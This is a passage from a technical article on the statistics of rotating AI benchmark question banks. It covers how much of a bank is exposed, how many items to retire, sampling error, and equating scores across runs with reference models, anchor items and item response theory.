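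When every item has the same chance of selection, the share of the next run that an observer recognizes equals coverage. When selection is uneven, coverage understates that share. In the chemistry example, an observer of five runs has seen 97% of the chemistry items but only 25% of the others. That is 32% of the bank, compared with 41% for an even draw. But half of the next run comes from the chemistry items, so the observer would recognize about 61% of it.

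Uneven selection also delays full coverage, but the delay is again a poor measure of security because most of it can be spent waiting for a few rare items. In *A note on the coupon-collector's problem*, Ferrante and Frigo (2012) derive an exact formula for unequal chances and find that one very rare type can account for nearly all of the wait. In one of their examples, a collector draws two individuals at a time from a population of four types with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 members. Seeing all four types takes 81.5 draws on average, and seeing the rarest takes 80.7. In the chemistry example, full coverage would take about 158 runs instead of 87, but nearly all the chemistry items would be known long before that.

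### Choosing a bank size and a retirement rate

An evaluator can also use these formulas to calculate how many items to write for a given limit on exposure. The evaluator first sets the run length, again 500 items in this example, based on how precise the scores need to be. The evaluator then counts the most runs that any one observer will see in the planning period, such as the 12 a year seen by the provider with three models.

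The evaluator next chooses the highest acceptable coverage, which is easier to judge in score points. In a bad case, the model correctly answers every item its provider has seen and 70% of the rest. Every ten percentage points of coverage then add three points to its score. If the evaluator accepts a ceiling of 50%, the score could be inflated by up to 15 points. That is a lot, but a lower ceiling would require a larger bank, smaller subsets or fewer runs.

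Setting the coverage formula equal to the ceiling C and solving for the bank size gives

N = n / (1 − (1 − C)^(1/k))

To reveal no more than half of the bank over 12 runs (C = 0.5, k = 12), the evaluator can use at most 5.6% of it per run, which requires a bank of about 8,900 items. A ceiling of 20% would require about 27,000. The 5,000-item bank in the running example would stay below 50% for only six runs.

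After the twelfth run, the evaluator has to start retiring items that the provider has seen and replacing them with new ones. To hold coverage at the ceiling, the number retired after each run must match the number that the next run will newly expose, which is

n(1 − C) / (1 − n/N)

To keep the provider from seeing more than 50% of the bank, the evaluator must replace about 265 items after each run, or 3% of the bank. Just before a run, the provider has seen 47% of the bank. The run contains about 235 items it has seen and 265 it hasn't, which brings coverage back to 50%. The evaluator then replaces 265 of the seen items, which requires about 3,200 new items a year.

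A larger bank does little to reduce that work. With only 5,000 items, the evaluator would have to start retiring items before the seventh run instead of the thirteenth, but would then need about 278 new items per run, just 13 more than with the larger bank. Bank size mainly determines when retirement has to begin. After that, the number of new items needed depends on the run length and the ceiling. A lower ceiling requires more new items, because more of each run has to be new to the provider.

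If the bank contains several versions of the same question, N in the estimate should be the number of source groups, not items. Each topic with a fixed quota also has to be large enough on its own, so a topic that supplies 50 items per run needs about 890 in total. An evaluator who tests models from several providers needs a separate record of which items each provider has seen. An item may be familiar to one provider and new to the others, so 265 is a minimum.

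Even for conventional adaptive tests, the best pool size is difficult to determine before the pool exists, according to Stocking (1994), whose *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools* looks back at five pools already in use. It therefore makes sense to treat the calculated size as a first estimate and revise it once the evaluator has real exposure rates.

An evaluator may need to retire some items early. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a method that monitors whether test takers start to answer an item correctly more often than expected. The method assumes that a leak spreads gradually, so the chance of a correct answer climbs towards 100% over time. An AI evaluator can't copy this directly. In the plan above, the provider's models would see an average item less than once a year, which is far too rarely to show a trend, and newer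 models may do better simply because they are more capable. It is more practical to compare a model's score on all the items its provider has seen with its score on unseen items of similar difficulty, and to retire the seen items sooner if a gap appears.

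## How much precision does a smaller sample cost?

A short run reveals less of the question bank than a long one, but its score is less precise. The evaluator can estimate the likely error in advance, and some ways of reducing it don't require showing the model more questions.

### The error of a random subset

Suppose a model answers three of the four items in a bank correctly, so its full score is 75%. The evaluator draws two items. Of the six possible pairs, three include the item the model gets wrong and give a score of 50%. The other three give 100%. Both scores are 25 points from the full score, so the standard error is 25 points. If the first item went back into the bank before the second draw, the standard error would be about 31 points.

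For a bank of any size, let p be the model's score on the whole bank. Each item deviates from that average by 1 − p if the model gets it right and by −p if it doesn't. The average squared deviation, σ², is p(1 − p). The error of a run is the sum of the deviations of its n items, divided by n. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the variance of this error from three facts:

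- An item is in the run with probability n/N. If presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, its variance is (n/N)(1 − n/N).
- A run has only n places, so drawing one item makes every other item slightly less likely. The covariance between the presences of two items is the variance above divided by −(N − 1).
- The deviations add up to zero over the whole bank, so the products of different items' deviations add up to minus the sum of the squares.

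Combining them gives a standard result from survey sampling:

variance of the run's score = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The first factor is the variance for draws with replacement. The second is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the run uses the whole bank. For the four-item bank, the formula gives a variance of 0.1875/2 × 2/3 = 0.0625, so the standard error is 0.25, or 25 points.

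In the running example, the first factor alone gives a standard error of 2.05 points, which was rounded to two earlier. The correction is 4,500/4,999, or about 0.90, and reduces the standard error to 1.94 points. About 95% of runs score within 1.96 standard errors of the full-set score, so this model would usually score between 66% and 74%.

The size of the bank hardly affects precision unless a run uses a large share of it. A run of 500 items has a standard error of 1.45 points with a bank of 1,000 items, 1.94 with 5,000 and 2.04 with 50,000. For the evaluator who expanded the bank to 8,900 items to limit a provider's coverage, the standard error would therefore rise by only 0.05 points. Shortening the runs reduces precision much more. Runs of 250 items would also halve the exposure per run, but they would raise the standard error to 2.8 points.

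### This bank or all questions of its kind

The 1.94-point figure describes how well a run estimates the model's score on these particular 5,000 items (the bank score). Evaluators often want to know something broader, such as how well the model answers chemistry questions in general. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from an unlimited, unseen population and asks what the model would score on that population (the general score).

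The finite-population correction doesn't apply to the general score, because the bank is only a sample. Even a run of all 5,000 items would estimate the general score with a standard error of 0.65 points, since other writers could have produced a slightly easier or harder bank. The uncorrected formula already includes both the variance from drawing the run (1.94²) and the variance from writing the bank (0.65²), which add up to 2.05².

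Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the driving theory test as an example where only the listed questions matter, because the whole list is public and people are meant to learn it. Wang argues that for most AI tests, people care about the underlying ability. The right figure is therefore 2.05 for a published claim about what a model can do and 1.94 for checking whether two runs of the same model agree.

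Retiring items also makes bank scores harder to compare over time. An evaluator who replaces 265 of 8,900 items after each of 12 monthly runs replaces more than a third of the bank in a year, so the January and December bank scores refer to different sets of questions. The general score is safer for comparisons over a year.

However, the population view relies on the strong assumption that the questions are a random sample. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode. They point out that these were all the problems from one period, not a random sample, and they call the population view an idealization. If the writers of a question bank systematically avoid some kind of question, that gap can't be detected from the standard error.

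### Noise in the questions and noise in the answers

The calculation so far assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same item. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Wang separates the resulting variance into two parts:

total variance = variance of the success chances across questions + average variance of the answers to one question

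Wang calls the parts data noise, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. If a model always solves 70% of the items and never solves the rest, its variance of 0.21 is all data noise, and its score depends entirely on which items the evaluator draws. If a different model has a 70% chance of solving each item, its variance is also 0.21, but it is all prediction noise, and the choice of items doesn't matter. A single run with one answer per item cannot distinguish these two models.

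The finite-population correction reduces only question noise, because drawing items without replacement doesn't make a model's answers more consistent. In the running example, the standard error of the bank score is therefore 1.94 points if the answers never vary, 2.05 if all the noise is in the answers, and in between for a real model.

Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides answer noise by K. In an example from Miller, the model's success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes answer noise twice as large as question noise. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

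Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeating questions helps in practice. They gave 16 models 99 problems, asking each problem five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a score by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for any model. The gain is small because the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, leaving little to average. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes output less random, so the gain could be larger at a higher one.

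For the median model, about 74% of the variance of a single answer was question noise. If that holds in the running example, one answer per item gives a standard error of 1.97 points for the bank score. A second answer to each item reduces it to 1.83, and unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 1.68. Using the second set of 500 answers on new items would reduce it to 1.34, so new items are clearly the better choice if only the number of answers matters.

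But 500 more items would double the exposure, while repeated answers reveal no new items and save the cost of writing replacements later. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and that five answers per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Expert-written questions can easily exceed that. The exact number of repeats matters little, though, because precision changes slowly around the best value.

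Repeated answers to the same question should not be counted as extra questions. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 answers to 99 problems as independent made the interval for new problems about half as wide as it should be. Repeats can be more useful when two models answer the same questions. Wang found that much of the question noise then cancels, which usually leaves answer noise as the larger of the two.

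Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In an example with true-or-false questions and success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero turns every chance into either 0 or 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the question noise, so the total noise for a single answer stays the same. It may also change the score itself, since the model behaves differently. For questions that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score, which removes answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

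### What stratifying saves

A stratified draw fixes the mix of topics and difficulty, which removes the variance between the strata's average scores and leaves only the variance within each stratum.

Suppose half the bank in the running example is easy and half is hard, and the model correctly answers 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. The variance within the strata is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, compared with 0.21 across the whole bank. If the evaluator draws 250 items from each half, the standard error of the bank score falls from 1.94 to 1.75 points. A simple random draw would need about 600 items to match that.

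Stratifying reduces the standard error more when scores differ more between strata. If the two halves were chemistry and history, with scores of 75% and 65%, stratifying would reduce the standard error by only 0.01 points. Fixed topic quotas are still useful if the evaluator wants a separate score for each topic, but stratifying by difficulty improves the precision of the overall score more. The evaluator can estimate difficulty from earlier models' results.

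*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores on random samples of 40 tasks had a standard error of 7.1 points, measured as the standard deviation over repeated draws. Adjusting each score afterwards so that every difficulty level counted in its proper proportion reduced the standard error to about 5.5 points. Matching that precision without the adjustment would have taken a little over 60 tasks.

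Equal quotas for strata of unequal size can reduce precision. Medicine makes up almost half of LLMEval-Fair's question bank, so an evaluator estimating the score on the whole bank from one run would have to give about 100 medical questions almost half the weight. For a model that answers 70% correctly in every discipline, the standard error would be at least 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random draw of 1,000 questions.

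### Groups of related items

Items made from the same template, passage or repository tend to succeed or fail together, so ten versions of one question tell the evaluator less than ten unrelated questions. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance when the evaluator draws m items from each source group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group. Grouping makes no difference if ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single item if ρ is 1. With ρ = 0.74, a run of 500 items in groups of ten has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66, so it is only as informative as 65 unrelated items.

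Qiu tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic questions into templates with many versions each. A small mathematics model answered 100 questions at a time, with the same mix of difficulty each time. Each score averaged 16 attempts per question, so most of the remaining noise came from the questions.

| Templates | Versions of each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
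| 100 | 1 | 2.65 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 points |

An analyst who ignored the templates would have computed a 95% interval of the same width in all four cases, but with ten templates that interval contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on separate questions. For ten templates, the formula then predicted a standard deviation 2.77 times as large as for 100 templates, but the measured ratio on questions outside the pilot was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula lacked a finite-population correction. The run with 100 templates used a large share of the templates available, which made its scores unusually steady. With the correction, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.49.

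Tasks from the same code repository are much less alike. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 repositories, and for the median of 129 submitted systems, differences between repositories explained only 3.4% of the variance. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories, rather than 40 at random, increased the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Taking five from each of eight repositories gave slightly steadier scores than a random draw, because it covered most of the repositories that had enough tasks.

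Miller found effects of a similar size in tests already in use. Allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same arithmetic questions in several languages.

For a rotating evaluation, the choice of draw involves an awkward trade-off. Suppose that the 5,000 items in the running example came from 500 templates with ten versions each, and that ρ is 0.74. The evaluator could draw 500 items in three ways:

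| Draw | Standard error of the bank score | Templates exposed in one run |
|---|---|---|
| All ten versions of 50 templates | 5.4 points | 50 |
| Simple random draw | 1.9 points | about 326 |
| One version of each template | 1.0 points | 500 |

The most precise draw shows the provider every template in the first run, while the draw that reveals the least is barely precise enough to be useful. The only real way to get both precision and secrecy is to write more templates with fewer versions of each. This also makes the general score more precise. With 500 templates, even a run of the entire bank would give that score a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 0.65 if the items were unrelated.

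If a run contains several items per group, the evaluator should multiply the uncorrected standard error by the square root of the design effect. With few groups, it is better to take ρ from other data, such as a rotating evaluation's earlier runs, than from the run itself. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, intervals that used ρ from a pilot contained the true score 93% of the time, compared with 85% for intervals made by resampling the templates within a run. The correction works less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

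### Errors measured on 70 benchmarks

Ling and colleagues measured how much error random subsets produce in practice. They took 70 benchmarks for which they had several models' results on every item, drew 10,000 random subsets at each of six sizes, and compared each model's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark. The table shows the average absolute error, in points, for 44 text benchmarks and ten agent benchmarks.

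| Share of the benchmark used | Text | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The average error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so for a 10% sample of the running example it would be about 1.6 points. That is half the average error for text benchmarks, mainly because most of them have far fewer than 5,000 items.

Small subsets of the agent benchmarks are less accurate for the same reason. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a 2% subset is about two tasks. Tau-bench has 165, and a 2% subset misses the full score by 21.6 points on average. The number of items matters more than the percentage. A 10% subset is usable when a benchmark has 5,000 questions but not when it has 165 tasks, so agent benchmarks are harder to rotate.

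The percentage of a test that is sampled still has some effect, as the finite-population correction predicts. Two percent of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, is 281 questions, and half of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is 273. The average error was 2.3 points on MMLU and 1.6 on GPQA. The correction alone would make the GPQA error about 0.7 times the MMLU error, which is close to the measured ratio.

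Some draws give much larger errors than the average. In the running example, the score differs from the bank score by more than 3.8 points in about one run in 20, and by more than five in one in 100. Ling and colleagues averaged the error over all the models tested on the same subset, and found that most draws had small errors but a few had much larger ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 10% subsets had an average error of 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 from draw to draw. A draw two standard deviations worse than average would be off by about 6.6 points for the typical model. Such draws happen when a subset is unusually easy or hard for every model, so testing more models on it doesn't help.

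BestRand is a proposed method for screening out unrepresentative subsets before the evaluator uses them. Five probe models first answer a random pool of items four times as large as the run. A program then draws 128 subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. When the run used 10% of the benchmark, this reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points for text and from 5.5 to 4.8 for agents.

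The pool for a run of 500 would contain 2,000 items, or 40% of the bank in the running example. An evaluator who used commercial probe models would expose all 2,000 to the models' providers, so BestRand only makes sense here with models that run on the evaluator's own computers.

### Intervals from small samples

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, each with a known true accuracy, the usual intervals contained that accuracy less often than they should have, which made the scores look more certain than they were.

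The problem is most obvious at the extremes. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to show that a model never makes mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies that are compatible with the observed score, judging each by the standard error it would imply. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 14 out of 20, it runs from 48% to 85%, compared with 50% to 90% for the usual interval.

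They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible accuracies and update it with the results. Bayesian intervals are easier to adapt to groups of related questions. The usual intervals were again too narrow for such groups in small samples, even after a correction for the grouping.

A run of 500 items is large enough for the usual interval around its overall score, but often too small for the same kind of interval around each topic score. If the run covers ten topics equally, each topic score rests on 50 items and has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The evaluator could combine several runs of the same model to report topic scores, but each new run would expose more of the bank.

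### How many items to use

The table below gives the 95% margin of error for a model that answers 70% of the 5,000 items correctly, with one answer per item and no related items. If the model's answers vary between attempts, the margin for the bank score lies between the values in the two margin columns. Both margins are 9% wider for a model that scores 50% and about a third narrower for one that scores 90%. The last column shows how much of the bank a provider can expect to have seen after 12 independent random draws.

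| Items per run | Margin for the bank score | Margin for the general score | Bank seen after 1 run | Bank seen after 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.6 points | ±12.7 points | 1% | 11% |
| 100 | ±8.9 | ±9.0 | 2% | 22% |
| 250 | ±5.5 | ±5.7 | 5% | 46% |
| 500 | ±3.8 | ±4.0 | 10% | 72% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±2.8 | 20% | 93% |
| 2,500 | ±1.3 | ±1.8 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0 | ±1.3 | 100% | 100% |

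## Can models that answered different questions be compared fairly?

Suppose two models have the same knowledge, and both would answer the same three items in a four-item bank correctly and miss the fourth. If both get the same two items, they always tie. If the evaluator splits the bank and gives each model a different half, one always scores 100% and the other 50%. If the evaluator draws two items at random separately for each model, they tie half the time and are 50 percentage points apart otherwise.

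These methods are all fair in the sense that none favours either model in advance. Over many draws, the difference between two equal models averages out to zero. But only a comparison on shared items reliably shows that they are equal, and a rotating evaluation often can't give every model the same items.

### How much shared items help

Suppose models A and B each answer n items from a bank of N, and m items appear in both runs. Let Sa² and Sb² be the variances of the two models' item scores across the bank, and let Sab be their covariance, which is positive if the models tend to miss the same items. (All three divide by N − 1 instead of N, which hardly matters for a large bank.) The difference between the two run scores then has

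variance = (Sa² + Sb²)(1/n − 1/N) − 2Sab(m/n² − 1/N)

The first part adds the two models' variances, and its 1/N is the finite-population correction. The second part subtracts twice the covariance of their errors, because shared errors cancel in the difference.

That covariance can be derived by writing each model's error as the average of the n deviations in its run. Multiplying the two errors pairs every item in A's run with every item in B's, which makes n² pairs. In m of these pairs, both items are the same, and the product of their deviations averages Sab(N − 1)/N. In the other n² − m pairs, the items differ, and the product averages −Sab/N because each model's deviations add up to zero over the bank. Adding all the products and dividing by n² gives Sab(m/n² − 1/N).

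S. M. Tam published this covariance in 1984 for surveys that keep part of their sample. Wood derives a more general version in *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators* (2008). In simple random sampling, the covariance depends on how much being in the first sample raises an item's chance of being in the second. If the draws are independent, that chance doesn't change, so the covariance is zero.

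In the running example, suppose both models would answer 70% of the bank correctly and their item scores correlate at 0.6. The standard error of the difference is 1.74 points if they share one subset, 2.75 if the evaluator draws a subset independently for each, and 2.84 if the subsets have no items in common. A four-point gap would exceed the 95% margin for a shared subset (3.4 points) but not for independent ones (5.4 points).

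The difference between two models' scores has 2.5 times as much variance with independent draws as with a shared subset. With a very large bank, each model would need about 1,250 items instead of 500 to make up for this. The finite-population correction lowers that to about 1,090 in the running example. A provider that runs both models would then see about 1,940 different items instead of 500.

Two models can still be validly compared if they answered different random subsets. Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference using only their published scores and standard errors. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With the uncorrected figure of 2.05 points for each model, this is 2.90 points, which slightly overstates the uncertainty for independent or disjoint subsets and greatly overstates it for a shared subset.

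The formula leaves out answer noise, which sharing questions doesn't cancel because two models' random errors are unrelated. Wang's rule of thumb, which includes this noise, is that the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score when both answer the same questions once. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 between single answers, so the 0.6 used here is a little optimistic.

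Wang shows how much shared questions and repeated answers help detect differences between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model's score is analyzed separately, two models must differ by about 12 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to eight points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between two and four.

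### When a draw is hard for every model

Ling and colleagues split each model's error on a subset into two parts. The first, the common shift, is the average error of all the models on that subset, which equals the difference between the subset's average difficulty and the bank's. The second is the remaining error, which is specific to that model. On a hard subset, the common shift lowers every model's score by the same amount.

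With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, the common shift in the running example is typically about 1.56 points, and each model's own error is about 1.17. Adding more models cannot reduce the shift below about 1.51 points. It would disappear only if models found different questions hard, which they seldom do. Across 50 benchmarks, the scores of 99.4% of model pairs had a positive covariance on average. Ling and colleagues attribute this to similar designs, overlapping training data, and training one model on another's outputs.

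A score shift shared by all models tested on the same subset doesn't change their order. Errors specific to each model can still swap two that are close together, but rank correlations between subsets and full benchmarks are generally strong. The shared shift does distort absolute levels and trends. If the evaluator tests the same ten unchanged models in spring and autumn, each time on a new shared subset, the standard error of their average change is about 2.2 points. The average could easily rise by three or four points, which would look like progress across the industry.

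### One subset for a whole round

Giving every model in a round the same subset removes the common shift from comparisons within that round. It also exposes the fewest items, as the earlier coverage figures showed. However, it assumes that no model in the round has seen the subset before.

However, a company may release a model a month after the round. The evaluator can then give it the old subset, which the company may have logged during tests of an earlier model, or a new subset, which brings back the common shift. Sharing a subset within rounds doesn't help with comparisons between rounds either, so most evaluators will need one of the methods below as well.

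### A reference model

The evaluator can have one reference model answer the whole bank once, as well as every subset. If the reference model scores 70% on the bank but 67% on today's subset, that subset is probably harder than average, and the evaluator can raise the other models' scores on it to compensate.

The correction should be smaller than three points, because part of the reference model's shortfall on the subset is specific to that model. The best multiplier is the covariance between the two models' scores divided by the variance of the reference's score, which is 0.6 here. The evaluator would therefore add 1.8 points, giving a model that scored 68% on the subset an adjusted score of 69.8%. This reduces the standard error of one model's score from 1.94 to 1.56 points. Adding the full three points would reduce it only to 1.74.

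Several references work better than one because their errors partly cancel. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two models on independent draws, assuming that every pair of models has a correlation of 0.6 and that answer noise is negligible.

| Adjustment | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.75 points |
| One reference model | 2.20 |
| Five reference models | 1.89 |
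| None needed, shared subset | 1.74 |

Five reference models thus recover most of the benefit of a shared subset, even if the two models being compared answered no questions in common. On every benchmark that Ling and colleagues checked, a few models' scores partly explained how hard the items were for other models. Adding more models explained more of the difficulty, with diminishing gains.

Like BestRand's probe models, the references should run on the evaluator's own computers, so that using them exposes no more of the test set. This is possible with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The method also assumes that the references never change, but a company can update or withdraw a commercial model at any time.

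A reference model can become less useful even if it never changes. If new models are much stronger, the reference fails most of the items that distinguish them, and its scores correlate less with theirs. The evaluator can then run a stronger reference model on the whole bank. All reference models also have to answer each new item added to the bank.

Exam boards have a similar method, in which the same people take both versions of a test. *Deepening Understanding of Common Persons Design in Score Equating*, a simulation study presented in 2026, recommends it for high-security exams because it doesn't require repeating any items. The study found that the test-takers' characteristics had little effect on accuracy, and that changes in difficulty between the versions mattered more. People get tired and learn from the first version, but an evaluator can wipe a model's memory between runs.

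### Anchor items

Exam boards more often repeat some questions across versions of a test. These anchor items let them equate the versions, which means finding pairs of scores they can treat as interchangeable. In an example from *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025), 32 marks on one version might be worth 37 on another.

Suppose each run consists of 100 anchor items and 400 others, and the evaluator reports the score on the 400. Ten models take the spring run and ten different models take the autumn run:

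| | Average on the 400 | Standard deviation | Average on the anchors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 70% | 10 | 70% | 10 |
| Autumn | 69% | 10 | 72% | 8 |

The autumn models did worse than the spring models on their 400 items but better on the anchors, so they are probably stronger models that were given harder items. Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average, here first between the autumn items and the anchors, then between the anchors and the spring items. The autumn average of 69% corresponds to the autumn models' anchor average of 72%. For the spring models, 72% on the anchors is 0.2 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 72% on their 400 items. An autumn score of 69% is therefore equivalent to a spring score of 72%. An autumn score of 79% corresponds to 80% on the anchors and 80% in spring,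 so it gains only one point.

This correction assumes that the anchors represent the rest of the test and are equally hard for a given model in both seasons. It also requires enough models. With a correlation of 0.6, the ability gap measured on the anchors has a standard error of about 1.3 points for two groups of ten models and about 2.4 points for two groups of three. An error of 2.4 points is roughly as large as the typical difference in difficulty between two draws, so with three models per group the correction may add as much error as it removes.

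Benton and Carroll tested 69 equating methods on data from 1,000 real exams, splitting each exam into two overlapping versions. Their smallest samples had 50 candidates per version, far more than the number of models in most rounds of AI testing. Many methods performed about equally well, and the researchers could generally rule out only a few options, including leaving scores unadjusted.

The greatest danger is that the anchor items leak. Suppose three of the ten autumn models have trained on the anchors and each answers 20 points more of them correctly. The autumn average on the anchors rises from 72% to 78%, so the evaluator overestimates both the strength of the autumn models and the difficulty of their other 400 items. This inflates every autumn model's adjusted score relative to the spring models, even if that model never trained on the anchors. An autumn score of 69%, for example,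 is adjusted to 78% instead of 72%.

Jurich (2011), in *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating*, found the same effect in simulated exams. Cheating raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised version, and none of the five methods Jurich compared adequately corrected for this. Jurich also points out that anchor items are the most likely to leak because they appear in the most versions.

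In the running example, the 100 anchors would have an exposure rate of 100%, so a provider would have all of them after one run. Two runs would share about 133 items on average instead of 50. Because the anchors don't count towards the score, memorizing them wouldn't directly improve it, but it would distort the adjustment. The evaluator could use different anchors for each pair of neighbouring rounds, so that spring and autumn share one set and autumn and winter another. Comparing rounds further apart would then require several adjustments in a row, and their errors would build up. If each adjustment has an independent error of 1.3 points, four have a combined error of 2.6 points.

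### Item response theory

Linear equating treats a test as a single score. Item response theory (IRT) describes each item separately, so that a model's result can be interpreted whatever mix of items it received. The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives every test taker an ability θ and every item a difficulty b on the same scale, and predicts

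chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their logarithm is ability minus difficulty, θ − b. If two models attempt the same item, subtracting their log-odds removes b and leaves the difference in ability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this property to compare how well a model answers the same questions in different languages.

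More complex versions give each item two more numbers. Discrimination, a, multiplies θ − b, and a larger value makes the curve steeper. A floor, c, allows for lucky guesses and might be about 25% for a question with four options.

A computer estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. But adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. Programs often set the average ability to zero, which means that zero stands for a different level in spring than in autumn. Linking puts the two scales together. Suppose three anchor items have these estimated difficulties:

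| Anchor | Spring scale | Autumn scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The items look easier in autumn because the autumn models are stronger. The average difference is 0.5, so the evaluator adds 0.5 to every autumn ability and difficulty. An autumn model with an ability of 0.6 moves to 1.1 and now ranks above a spring model with 0.9. To report percentages, the evaluator averages each model's predicted chance of answering correctly over all the items in the bank. If these three items were the whole bank, the autumn model would get 70% and the spring model 66%.

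If the items also differ in discrimination, the two scales may have different units as well as different zeros. The mean-sigma method then multiplies the autumn figures by the ratio of the standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties on the two scales, in addition to shifting them.

A leak does the same damage as before. If training on the third anchor makes it look 1.5 units easier in autumn, its difference rises from 0.4 to 1.9 and the average difference rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Every autumn model then gains half a unit, and the example model goes from 70% to 79%. Using the median difference of 0.6 would have limited the harm. But no statistical method can help if all the anchors have leaked to the same extent, because they still agree with one another.

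IRT also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model. A bank that mixes law and programming may violate these assumptions, since one model can be better at law and another at programming. A separate scale for each subject would help, but each scale would have fewer items.

The more complex versions are also more sensitive to quirks in the data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that adding a discrimination parameter changed which items looked most informative, and favoured items that behaved differently across languages. Benton and Carroll consider a Rasch method a good default for equating. It also has the advantage of ranking models that answered the same items in the order of their raw scores. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), using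 a three-parameter model moved between 23% and 31% of more than 3,000 language models by over ten places from their accuracy ranking.

A rotating evaluation may not collect enough answers to estimate the difficulties. In the running example, the average item has only two answers after 20 runs. Li and colleagues had results from thousands of models on public benchmarks. They divided the items into subsets of at least 100, estimated difficulties separately for each subset, and linked the scales through the models, which had all answered every item. An evaluator could do the same in private with open-weight models, without adding exposure or needing anchors. This still assumes that difficulties estimated from open models also hold for the commercial models under test. Li and colleagues found that their estimates carried over reasonably well to unfamiliar model families and newer models.

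Replacing items makes the scale harder to maintain. Wang and Kolen (2001), in *Evaluating Comparability in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, warn that errors in the estimated difficulties of new items can make a scale drift from its original meaning. They cite a simulation in which two methods of adding items caused drift in opposite directions. They also observe that research on rotating item pools had focused more on security than on whether scores remained comparable.

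### Keeping some items to measure change

Sometimes the evaluator mainly wants to know how much a new version of a model improves on the old one. Surveys measure this kind of change by keeping part of their sample from one round to the next, as the Current Population Survey does. Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist (2011), in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design*, measured the benefit of this overlap with data from the Swedish Labour Force Survey. Reducing the overlap from seven eighths to one half doubled the variance of the estimated change in employment. For unemployment, which is less persistent, the variance rose by only 29%.

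Overlap between subsets helps more when two models' results on the same questions tend to be similar. This is probably truer of two versions of one model than of two unrelated models, so the table also includes a correlation of 0.8.

| Items kept from the previous run | Standard error of the change, correlation 0.6 | Standard error of the change, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.74 points | 1.23 points |
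| 375 | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| 250 | 2.35 | 2.21 |
| 0 | 2.84 | 2.87 |

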